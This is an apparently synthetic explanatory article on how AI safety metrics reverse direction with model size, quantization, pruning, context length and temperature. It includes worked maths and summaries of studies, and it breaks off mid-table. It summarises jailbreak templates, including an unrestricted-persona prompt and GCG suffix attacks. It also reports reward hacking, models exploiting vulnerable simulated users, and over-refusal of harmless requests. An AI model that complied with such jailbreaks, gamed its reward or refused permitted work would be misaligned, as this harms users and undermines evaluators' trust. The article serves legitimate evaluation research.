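# When safety trends reverse: how measured AI safety changes direction with model size, compression, context length and temperature

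## Safety metrics, engineering settings and what counts as a reversal

Researchers often measure the safety of a large language model, a program that writes text, by counting how many harmful requests it declines. The count depends on the model and on engineering choices that have little to do with safety. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of one). With the padding, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, went from declining about 5% of the tasks to declining about 40%. Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, started at about 80% and declined fewer tasks as the filler grew.

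A reversal is a change in the sign of the relation between an engineering setting and a safety metric. Reversals matter because people test only some combinations of model and setting and infer the results for the rest.

### The settings

Model size is the number of weights in a model, which are the numerical values set during training. Larger models are generally more capable but cost more per answer, so developers often release one design in several sizes, the smallest of which may fit on a phone.

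Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A weight normally takes 16 bits; at 4 bits it can have only one of sixteen values. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7 and the sixteen values are spaced 0.1 apart across that range. A weight of 0.234 then becomes 0.2, a rounding error of −0.034. Each weight is rounded this way, so the quantized model has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding errors. Two 4-bit copies made by different methods have different errors, so it helps to refer to a particular build, meaning one compressed copy made by one method at one precision.

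*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives less memory and shorter waiting times as the usual reasons for quantizing a model. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), rounding to 4 bits shrinks a model to roughly a quarter of its former size with little loss of ability. A third party often makes the quantized copy with a single command, so the model on someone's laptop is usually not the one that went through the safety tests.

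Pruning sets some weights to zero, typically the ones that seem to contribute least. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. A sparse model can take less storage and runs faster on hardware that can skip the zeros.

Context length is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model is given when it answers, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and the results of previous steps. Hadeliya and colleagues report that the maximum has grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast. Long contexts make agents possible. These are models that work through many steps with tools such as a search engine. The setting that matters for safety is the amount of text actually present, which may be far below the maximum.

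Temperature sets how random the choice of each next token is. The model gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If a reply could begin with either "I", as in "I can't help with that", or "Sure", and "I" scores two units higher, the model opens with "I" 88% of the time at a temperature (T) of 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Developers lower the temperature for predictable output and raise it for variety.

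Users can set the temperature on some models but not on others. AWS's *Request and Response*, a documentation page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives a temperature range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, returns an error when a user of Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets any value except the default, and a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, contains a similar error message from a GPT-5-series model. Outside testers cannot check how temperature affects safety on models like these.

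### The metrics

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit harmful content that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers usually count requests rather than individual attempts, and differ in how many tries they allow per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. One published comparison reported success rates of 0.89 for a method with 392 tries per request and 0.31 for a rival with a single try, so the two rates measure different things.

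A harm score measures how much of a harmful task the model accomplished, usually from 0 to 1. Hadeliya and colleagues used a rubric that checks, for example, whether an agent called all the necessary tools in the right order. Other graders estimate how harmful the content of the reply is.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Testers measure it with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

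The refusal rate alone is not enough to measure safety, as the invented numbers below illustrate for a model and two altered copies.

| | Harmful requests declined | Harmful requests that got usable help | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Copy A | 90 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Copy B | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Copy A has the highest refusal rate but does the most damage, because it gives real help in nine of the ten cases where it answers. It also refuses a quarter of the harmless requests. Copy B answers often, but mostly with vague text or a safe alternative.

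Real models can be nearly as hard to interpret. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals of harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals of harmless requests on the same set of prompts. Google's Gemma 2 9B declined 95.8% of harmful requests and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B declined 75.4%. The stricter Gemma gave fewer harmful replies (2.2% against 6.7%) but declined more harmless requests (14.7% against 4.1%). The smaller Qwen3-1.7B declined 38.3% of harmful requests and gave harmful replies to 20.4%, so at least two fifths of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training had a measured refusal rate of zero because the software looked for stock refusal phrases, whereas this model opens by remarking that the request is illegal and then suggests something else. The automatic grader marked 34.5% of its replies as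 harmful, against 4.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader mistook long, safe alternatives for harmful instructions, which is plausible, but people would have to read the replies to confirm it.

A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model declined to answer 0% of questions that rest on a false premise at 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% at 128,000. Over-refusal of harmless requests can also fall while safety stays comparable, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports for models trained on the reasons for declining but not on the statement of refusal itself.

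### How sure a measured change is

We express changes in rates in percentage points. If a refusal rate goes from 40% to 50%, we report a rise of ten points, which is a relative increase of 25%.

Any test uses a limited set of prompts, so careful studies report a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Kaya measured a change of −1.3 points in one 8-bit build's compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), with an interval from −3.8 to +1.0. The interval includes zero, so the direction of the change is unknown. A claim of reversal requires two changes of opposite sign, each with an interval that excludes zero.

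Labels on individual prompts change much more than overall rates do. If eight prompts in a hundred switch from refusal to compliance and seven switch the other way, the rate shifts by one point, but the churn, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, is 15%. Kaya found churn of 3 to 10% in 8-bit builds of three models whose rates had moved by at most 1.2 points. Random sampling has a similar effect. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) ran 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and 18 to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. A few prompts switching from refusal to compliance after an engineering change are therefore weak evidence that the change affected safety.

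Labels come from a judge, usually another language model, sometimes a keyword list or a person. Judges make mistakes, and whether the mistakes matter for reversals depends on one property, which Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work out. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and c the share of other replies that it correctly labels as something else. The measured rate is

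m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

If s and c stay the same before and after the change, the measured difference equals the true difference times (s + c − 1). With s = 0.8 and c = 0.9, that factor is 0.7, so a true fall from 60% to 50% appears as a fall from 52% to 45%. The measured effect is smaller than the true effect but has the same sign, provided the judge is better than chance.

Suppose the change affects how the model words its refusals, so that s drops to 0.7 while the true refusal rate rises from 60% to 65%. The measured rate then falls from 52% to 49%, even though the model has become more likely to refuse. The cause can be mundane. One keyword list that Abbas and colleagues examined missed refusals from a whole model family because the models typed a curly apostrophe. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about comparisons between systems. In their example, two systems both have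 a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

### Three kinds of reversal

Let f(x) be the value of a safety metric for one model at setting x, and let Δ be the change in f when a developer moves from one setting to another. We orient every metric so that higher means safer, because otherwise a rising refusal rate and a falling attack success rate would look like conflicting results.

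A reversal along a setting happens within one model when the slope df/dx changes sign as x increases. For settings that come in steps, such as 8, 6 and 4 bits, f rises between one pair of neighbouring steps and falls between another. Showing a reversal takes at least three test points. In the padding experiment, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose up to 200,000 tokens and was lower at 800,000. Because each model has only one size, testing for a reversal with model size means comparing a family of models that differ in little else.

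A reversal between models occurs when the same change has opposite effects on two models, so that Δ_A > 0 and Δ_B < 0 on the same metric. Abbas and colleagues found a clear example in over-refusal. On the same 250 safe prompts, the same 4-bit method raised over-refusal by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kaya reports better-known opposite shifts under 4-bit quantization, but they do not quite meet the condition because the two models shifted on different tests.

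A difference in sign alone is weak evidence of a reversal. Kadadekar uses a related condition for pairs of metrics, one for text quality and one for safety. A pair meets the condition if the two metrics rise and fall together across the quantized versions of one model but move in opposite directions across those of another. All 36 pairs in that study met it. But the condition ignores how certain each sign is. With six models, random signs would all agree only about 3% of the time, so noise alone would make most pairs meet the condition.

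In a reversal between metrics or test environments, the same change to the same model gives Δ > 0 on one measurement and Δ < 0 on another. When Abbas and colleagues quantized the small model SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits, its accuracy at telling correct answers from fabricated ones rose by 9.8 points when scored by comparing the probabilities it assigned to each answer's text, but fell by 13.6 points when scored by the letter it picked. In a comparison of test environments, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found that larger models learned to exploit vulnerable simulated users less in a therapy chat (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72).

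When a safety metric reverses as a setting changes, two models can also show opposite trends over the same range. For example, two models' refusal rates might both rise and then fall as the context grows, the first turning at 50,000 tokens and the second at 300,000. A study that compares only 100,000 with 200,000 tokens would show the first model getting worse and the second improving, which may be mistaken for a fundamental difference in how the models respond to length.

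### What people infer from a trend

Evaluators use results from the settings they tested to estimate safety at the settings in between. These estimates are reliable only if the metric has no turning point in that range. For example, a model might refuse 80% of harmful requests at a context length of 1,000 tokens and 78% at 200,000. Its refusal rate would stay between those two values if it had no turning point, but it could also drop to 50% at 50,000 tokens and then recover.

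Lawmakers and companies base some rules on thresholds. A rule may impose duties on a developer, or end a permission, once a measured quantity, such as the computing power used in training, passes a fixed value. This makes sense if models above the threshold tend to be riskier than those below it. If the trend reverses, the rule can impose heavier duties on developers of the safer models.

Forecasters predict how future models will behave by extending the trend in past results, but those results can't show a turning point at a size nobody has built yet. The choice of metric can matter just as much. From the eleven models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained, a forecaster who plotted only the therapy chats would predict that the next, larger model will exploit people less, while a forecaster who plotted only the political questions would predict the opposite.

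## Mathematical models of how a safety trend can reverse

The five models below show simple ways a safety trend can reverse. Each also rules out certain patterns, so measurements can count against it. Numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless they are attributed to a named study. Several examples track harm or compliance, where a peak is a low point in safety.

### Willingness times ability

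A language model does harm only if it attempts a harmful task and succeeds at it. Let w be its willingness, the share of harmful requests it attempts, and c its ability, the share of those attempts that yield something usable. The average harm per request is

h = w · c.

Suppose a developer prunes a growing share of a model's weights, which wears away its refusals and its skills together. Willingness rises and ability falls. If x is the sparsity, the slope of harm is

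dh/dx = h · (w′/w + c′/c),

where w′ and c′ are the slopes of w and c. Harm rises while the relative growth of willingness exceeds the relative fall of ability, and it turns where the two are equal.

| Sparsity | Willingness w | Ability c | Harm h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

From low to medium sparsity, willingness grows by a factor of 2.5 and ability shrinks by a factor of 1.5, so harm rises by two thirds. From medium to high sparsity, willingness grows by a factor of 1.6 but ability shrinks by a factor of 6, so harm falls by almost three quarters. The refusal rate, 1 − w, drops from 80% to 50% to 20%. Safety therefore declines steadily when measured by refusals, but falls and then rises when measured by harm.

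Two models can also move in opposite directions under this formula. A larger model with the same willingness at each step but abilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have harm of 0.18, 0.40 and 0.56. In a test at medium and high sparsity, the first model would get safer and the larger one more dangerous, although pruning eroded the refusals of both equally.

The formula is true by definition if c is measured on the harmful requests that the model attempted. It becomes an empirical claim when c is measured on something else, such as harmless tasks of similar difficulty. The formula can also give the wrong result when applied to averages, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose a model attempts half of the harmful requests and always succeeds, and refuses the other half, which it could not have completed. Its harm is 0.5, but its average willingness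 times its average ability is 0.25.

If harm fell while willingness and ability on matched harmless tasks both held steady, that would count against the mathematical model. A fall in compliance with ability intact would be consistent with the model, but it would show that something other than lost skill caused the fall. Kaya reports what looks like an example of this second case. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, yet it had lost less general quality than the other two 4-bit models in the study, judging by the likelihood each assigned to ordinary replies.

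### Temperature with two possible openings

Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, as a refusal or as compliance, and the opening settles the rest. This is crude but not absurd, since Kaya cites evidence that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. Let the refusal margin m be the score of the refusing opening minus the score of the complying one. The temperature formula then gives a probability of compliance of

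p = 1 / (1 + exp(m/T)).

As the temperature rises, p rises towards 50% if m is positive and falls towards 50% if m is negative. p therefore never changes direction for a single prompt, but its average over several prompts can. In the example below, 95% of prompts have a margin of 2, so the model refuses them under greedy decoding, and the other 5% have a margin of −0.5.

| Temperature | Compliance, m = 2 | Compliance, m = −0.5 | Overall |
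|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 62.2% | 14.4% |

At low temperatures, the model still refuses almost all the prompts it used to refuse, and it starts to decline some of the borderline prompts it used to answer. Above a temperature of about 0.32, compliance rises because the model starts answering prompts from the much larger refused group faster than it starts declining borderline ones.

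In general, the slope of average compliance with respect to temperature is the average of m · p(1 − p) over all prompts, divided by T². The factor p(1 − p) is largest for prompts near 50%, so at low temperatures the prompts with margins closest to zero determine the direction. Compliance falls at first if the model answers those prompts and rises if it refuses them. If the 5% group had a margin of −4 instead of −0.5, compliance at T = 0.3 would be 5.1%, a slight rise. Compliance can therefore move in opposite directions in two models with identical greedy results when the temperature rises slightly. The dip in the example is small, though, and would amount to about six of the 876 prompts that Larsen used.

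*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work that substantially raised the rate of harmful replies just by changing decoding settings such as temperature. This fits the right-hand side of the curve. The paper's proposed method first checks how the greedy reply begins, returns that reply if it is a refusal, and otherwise samples at high temperature. In the example, this would reduce compliance at T = 1 from 14.4% to 3.1%. It would also remove the reversal, because temperature would then affect only the borderline prompts, whose compliance only falls as temperature rises.

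Larsen's results are harder to fit with the two-option model. Prompts did change label more often at higher temperatures, as it implies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share that changed between random seeds grew from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. But compliance across the four models was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. The two-option model can produce a figure that low if refusals have very large margins. For example, margins of 10 and −0.5 give 3.1% compliance at T = 1. But then no more than about 5% of prompts would change label, compared with 12 to 24% in Larsen's tests. Some of those changes involve a third label, partial compliance, which the two-option model leaves out.

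Larsen suggests that the output at T = 1 may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. Usable compliance would then be the product of willingness and ability. If every token has a 0.5% chance of making the reply incoherent, a 200-token answer stays coherent with a probability of 0.995^200, or 37%, and compliance of 14.4% turns into about 5.3% usable compliance. Reading the replies could settle the matter. Garbled attempts would support Larsen's explanation, whereas clean refusals of prompts that the model answered at T = 0 would suggest that those prompts were borderline.

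The model also allows no variation between seeds at T = 0, but 5 to 12% of prompts changed label. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic and to mistakes by the judge. The arithmetic differences can change the label only for prompts whose margin is close to zero at some early token.

### Small changes to the weights

Let f be a safety metric, W a model's weights and E the rounding errors from quantization. If the errors are small and f is smooth,

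f(W + E) ≈ f(W) + Σ_i g_i E_i,

where the gradient g_i is the rate at which f changes with weight i. The sum is the inner product of the gradient and the error. Reversing the sign of every error therefore reverses the sign of the shift.

If three weights have gradients 2, −1 and 0.5 and errors 0.03, −0.04 and 0.02, the metric shifts by 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.01 = +0.11, or 11 points. Reversing the signs of all three errors gives −11 points. Swapping the first two original errors gives −0.08 − 0.03 + 0.01 = −0.10, so the same three errors, assigned to different weights, lower the metric by 10 points. The average shift over all six orders of the original errors is only +0.5 points.

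This can explain why different quantized models give opposite results. Gradients differ between models and errors differ between quantization methods, so the sign of the shift can vary from build to build without following a general law. The same reasoning explains why 8-bit builds usually behave like their originals. Eight bits divide a range of weights into 255 steps and 4 bits into 15, so the 8-bit errors are about 17 times smaller.

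To get a reversal within one model as the errors grow, the formula needs a curvature term. If a scales the whole error up or down, the shift is

Δ(a) = g·a + q·a²,

where g is the first-order shift and q comes from the curvature of f. With g = +6 points and q = −2 points, the shift is +4 at a = 1, peaks at +4.5 at a = 1.5, returns to zero at a = 3 and reaches −8 at a = 4. A mirrored error (a = −1) separates the two terms. Half the difference between Δ(1) and Δ(−1) is g, and half their sum is q.

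Kaya ran this test on Llama-3.2-3B. The 4-bit rounding error lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 10.3 points and its mirror image raised it by 3.7, so g is about −7.0 and q is about −3.3. The interval for the mirrored model just includes zero, so the flip in sign is likely but not certain.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found a similar flip in a harmless preference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences from a copy prompted to prefer pandas. In two training runs, the trained models named the panda as their favourite animal with probabilities of 53% and 56%. Adding the rounding error of HQQ, a 4-bit method, raised these to 65% and 72%. Subtracting the same error lowered them to 44% and 47%, compared with about 41% and 40% for a perfectly linear response. In models trained openly on text about liking pandas, the effect also changed sign, but less symmetrically,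 with a rise of about 6 points and a fall of about 15.

The size of an error is a poor predictor of its effect. In a version of the test that left the output layer at 16 bits, HQQ raised the first group's panda probability to between 61% and 67%, while NF4, another 4-bit method, lowered it to between 28% and 30%. The overall sizes of the two methods' errors differed by only about 4%. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a similar result for activations, the intermediate values a model computes while it runs. Rounding them to three bits left 0.1% of the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated pattern, while random noise of the same size left 68%. Randomising only the signs of the rounding errors gave the same result as the noise. Rounding does more damage partly because all values below half a step become zero, so the errors share a direction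 and accumulate instead of cancelling.

Under greedy decoding, a refusal rate changes only when a prompt switches between refusal and compliance. The linear formula applies to each prompt's margin, and the effect on the rate depends on how many prompts have margins just above or below zero. Suppose 100 prompts are just on the refusing side and 20 are just on the complying side, and a random error pushes 30% of each group across. Thirty prompts switch to compliance and six switch to refusal, so compliance rises by 24 prompts. Reversing the sign of the error pushes different prompts across and also raises compliance.

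Either of two results would be evidence against the first-order argument as an account of the rate: a mirrored error that moves the metric in the same direction as the original error, or random errors whose average effect is clearly different from zero. The average effect of Kaya's random errors was close to zero. Masud and Shefa's three draws of random noise all weakened the panda preference, but three draws would all shift it in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The argument should also fail when errors are large. At 2 bits, Masud and Shefa's models no longer produced valid one-word answers.

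### Sums of power laws

Model size calls for a different approach, because a larger model is not a small change to a smaller one. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, starts from the burden of a risk, meaning the effort it takes to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The burden can be the number of failures that testers find with a fixed budget, the training data or compute needed to reach the target, or the general ability lost on the way. Canale assumes that the burden of risk r follows a power law,

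B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r),

where N is the model's capability, for example its number of parameters. If the developer's budget for safety grows in proportion to N, the burden per unit of budget is φ = B/N. It falls with size when the exponent is below 1 and rises when the exponent is above 1. For a budget that grows as N^β, the dividing line is β instead.

With several risks, the total burden is the sum B = Σ_r a_r N^(α_r). On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of this sum at a given size is the local exponent

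α = d ln B / d ln N = Σ_r s_r α_r,

where s_r is the share of risk r in the total burden. It is an average of the individual exponents, weighted by these shares. A share grows if its risk grows faster than the total, so ds_r/d ln N = s_r(α_r − α). Substituting this gives

dα/d ln N = Σ_r s_r α_r(α_r − α) = Σ_r s_r(α_r − α)² = Var(α).

A variance is never negative, so the local exponent can only rise with size, or stay constant if all the risks have the same exponent. The burden per unit of budget can therefore fall and then rise, but not rise and then fall.

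Suppose φ = 10·N^(−0.5) + 0.01·N^(0.5), which means that the two risks have exponents of 0.5 and 1.5.

| N | First risk | Second risk | Total φ | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 3.16 | 3.19 | 1.49 |

Safety requires relatively fewer resources as N grows to 1,000, and relatively more after that. A developer who measured only the models at 100 and 10,000 would see no change. One who fitted a power law to the models at 100 and 1,000 would get an exponent of 0.76 and forecast φ = 0.21 at 100,000, which is one-fifteenth of the true value.

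Canale proves that this error is always an underestimate. The slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of the local exponents in the range it covers. Since the local exponent only rises with size, the fit can't exceed the exponent at the top of the range or at any larger size. Undetected risks increase the error if they grow at least as fast as the detected ones. In a simulation with made-up exponents, Canale's fit to the detected failures of small models gives 0.91, whereas the exponent for all failures approaches 1.30. The rise in the local exponent accounts for 0.24 of the 0.39 gap, and undetected risks account for the other 0.15.

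Canale's simulation models what happens when corrections accumulate. Each correction permanently uses up some of the model's capability, and the model doubles in size every round.

- The fastest-growing risk that developers correct decides the long-run outcome. With exponents of 0.6, 1 and 1.15, the share of capability left over rises from 53% to 61% in the first six rounds, but by round 22 the model can no longer pay for its corrections.
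- If that largest exponent is above 1, a developer who wants to keep the leftover share above a fixed floor eventually has to enlarge the model by an ever greater factor each round.
- An audit that finds some hidden failures and raises no false alarms gives an upper bound on true alignment, the share of all failures that developers have corrected. With 90 corrected and 30 hidden failures, true alignment is 75%. An audit that finds 24 of the hidden ones puts it at 79%, and an evaluation that finds none puts it at 100%.

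The result about the rising exponent assumes that every risk follows a power law with a fixed exponent and a positive coefficient, and that burdens add up. Any of these assumptions can fail. A type of failure may level off or vanish in large models, so a fit on small models can be too high. U-shaped scaling would be an example if medium-sized models do a distractor task that the largest ones learn to ignore. Burdens may not add up, since Canale's measurements include cases where training against one risk also reduced another. A new training method can also change the exponents.

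A local exponent that clearly falls with size would therefore contradict the model. A rising exponent would be consistent with it but wouldn't prove that the burden is a sum of power laws, because many other curves also bend upwards. The accumulation results depend on less realistic assumptions. Canale notes that real corrections don't lock up weights and that developers largely retrain larger models, so the old burden doesn't carry over.

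### Over-optimization of a proxy reward

Developers often train a reward model to score replies, using people's choices between pairs of replies. They then optimize a language model for high scores, either by reinforcement learning (RL) or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is a proxy for what people want, and raising it improves replies at first but can later make them worse.

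Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at a time when GPT-3 models were the standard test subjects. Human judgements were expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its scores counted as the true reward, and its choices served as training data for proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's distribution of replies has moved from where it started. The true reward R followed

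R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β·ln d) for RL.

α and β are constants fitted to the data and are unrelated to Canale's exponents. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for RL.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak comes at about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples, the reward falls to 1.16. The RL peak is much harder to locate in advance because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, it comes at a KL divergence of 20 if β is 0.4 and 41 if β is 0.35, so a modest error in fitting β can double the amount of optimization that appears safe.

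Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at up to n = 60,000. They also found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. The true reward in these experiments measured how well replies followed instructions in general, so the results apply to safety only by analogy.

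Ordinary noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, then choosing a higher proxy score always raises the expected true reward by a fixed fraction of the increase. The fraction is one half when the two variances are equal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

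Later work has made the rise and fall look less universal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the proxy's error, but it becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample to the rise and fall, a proxy that is wrong by a constant. Such a proxy ranks all replies correctly, so selecting for it never lowers the expected true reward.

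Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four possible courses for the true reward: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. The last two would contradict Gao and colleagues' formulas with positive α and β. Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. That is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for replies whose proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 for all others. Its expected value under best-of-n is

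(0.9^n − 0.5^n) + (1 − 0.99^n),

which is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.63 again at n = 100. There are two turning points. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without some such condition, one observed peak doesn't guarantee that the decline will continue.

The exact formula is also less certain than its good fit suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL formula to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula. Formulas that give similar values over the tested range can give different ones beyond it.

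Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

More optimization helps only until K reaches about log M. Beyond that point, the data can't support further gains and the developer risks over-optimizing. Extra data raises the ceiling modestly, by a factor of √2, or 41%, when going from a thousand comparisons to a million. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M and log M fitted about equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in peak reward. With larger proxies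 and noise-free comparisons, √log M fitted significantly better. The rule gives the height of the ceiling and the amount of optimization needed to reach it, but not how fast true reward falls after that.

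## Experiments that remove weights or numerical precision step by step

A before-and-after comparison gives a single difference, whose sign may depend on how much the researchers removed. In a step-by-step experiment, they remove more of one trained model's weights or numerical precision at each step and run the same prompts on every version. The training data and safety training stay the same, so a change in the trend's direction must come from the removal, from chance or from the judge scoring the responses. The tested steps limit how precisely researchers can locate the turning point, so if refusals peak at 20% sparsity in a test at 0, 10, 20 and 30%, the true peak could be anywhere between 10 and 30%.

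### An early reversal under pruning

*Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) pruned LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, three chat models with 7 billion parameters each. These models are from 2023 and far behind current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The pruning method, WANDA, gives each weight an importance score,

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖,

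where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j on some sample text. For each output, WANDA sets the incoming weights with the lowest scores to zero. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 8 scores 0.8, so WANDA would remove the larger weight first. Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, to 10, 20 and 30% sparsity. They didn't retrain the models afterwards.

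The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, such as misinformation and cybercrime, and put each into ten jailbreak templates. One template tells the model to play a forum user named Kevin who has no restrictions. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each of the 2,250 replies as refused, incomplete or correct.

LLaMA-2 Chat refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, with an average improvement of 8.5% across the five categories, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed. Pruning only the attention layers helped LLaMA-2 Chat more than pruning all layers or only the other layers, so the effect depends on which layers are pruned as well as on the level of sparsity.

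The labels make the rise in refusal rate more convincing than the fall. Hasan and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks, so failed attempts to help couldn't have raised the refusal rate. The same rule means some of the extra "jailbreaks" at 30% may have been irrelevant or wrong answers, so the amount of usable harmful help may not have risen even though the refusal rate fell.

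Hasan and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularization. They argue that pruning removes some of the quirks a model picked up in training and helps it handle unfamiliar inputs such as jailbreaks. They offer four pieces of evidence, the first three from LLaMA-2 Chat.

- Attention became more concentrated with pruning. The effect levelled off at 20%, so it can't explain why refusals fell at 30%.
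- Tokens in the harmful task directed more of their attention to each other and less to the surrounding template. This measure did peak at 20%, like the refusal rate. With only four sparsity levels, though, two unrelated curves could easily peak at the same one.
- The 20% sparse model had higher perplexity on the jailbreak prompts than the original did, even for tasks on which the two had similar perplexity without a template. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The result could mean that the sparse model is more sensitive to strange prompts, as Hasan and colleagues suggest, or just that it has become worse at modelling them.
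- In simulated linear regressions, removing the 30% of coefficients with the lowest WANDA scores reduced the error on new data in 11 of 12 settings. The largest reduction was about 2% and most were well below 1%, which seems too small to explain much about a language model.

Lost ability probably doesn't explain the extra refusals. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 48.3 to 47.5. The damage was clearer at 30% sparsity, where accuracy on school maths problems fell from 19.7% to 15.5%.

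### How much of it survives a statistical check

If the 2,250 prompts were independent, the margin of error on a change in the refusal rate would be at most about 3 points, and a rise of 8.5 points would clearly exceed it. But 225 prompts share each template, and pruning may affect them in similar ways. If the changes within a template have a correlation of only 0.05, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 224 × 0.05), or 3.5, to about 10 points. Results for each template would show whether the improvement was general or came from one or two of them.

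Hasan and colleagues also ran two tests on LLaMA-2 Chat with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. One used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. The other put the requests into the jailbreak templates.

| Sparsity | GCG successes, out of 10 | Template prompts not refused, out of 5,720 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 21 |
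| 10% | 5 | 16 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
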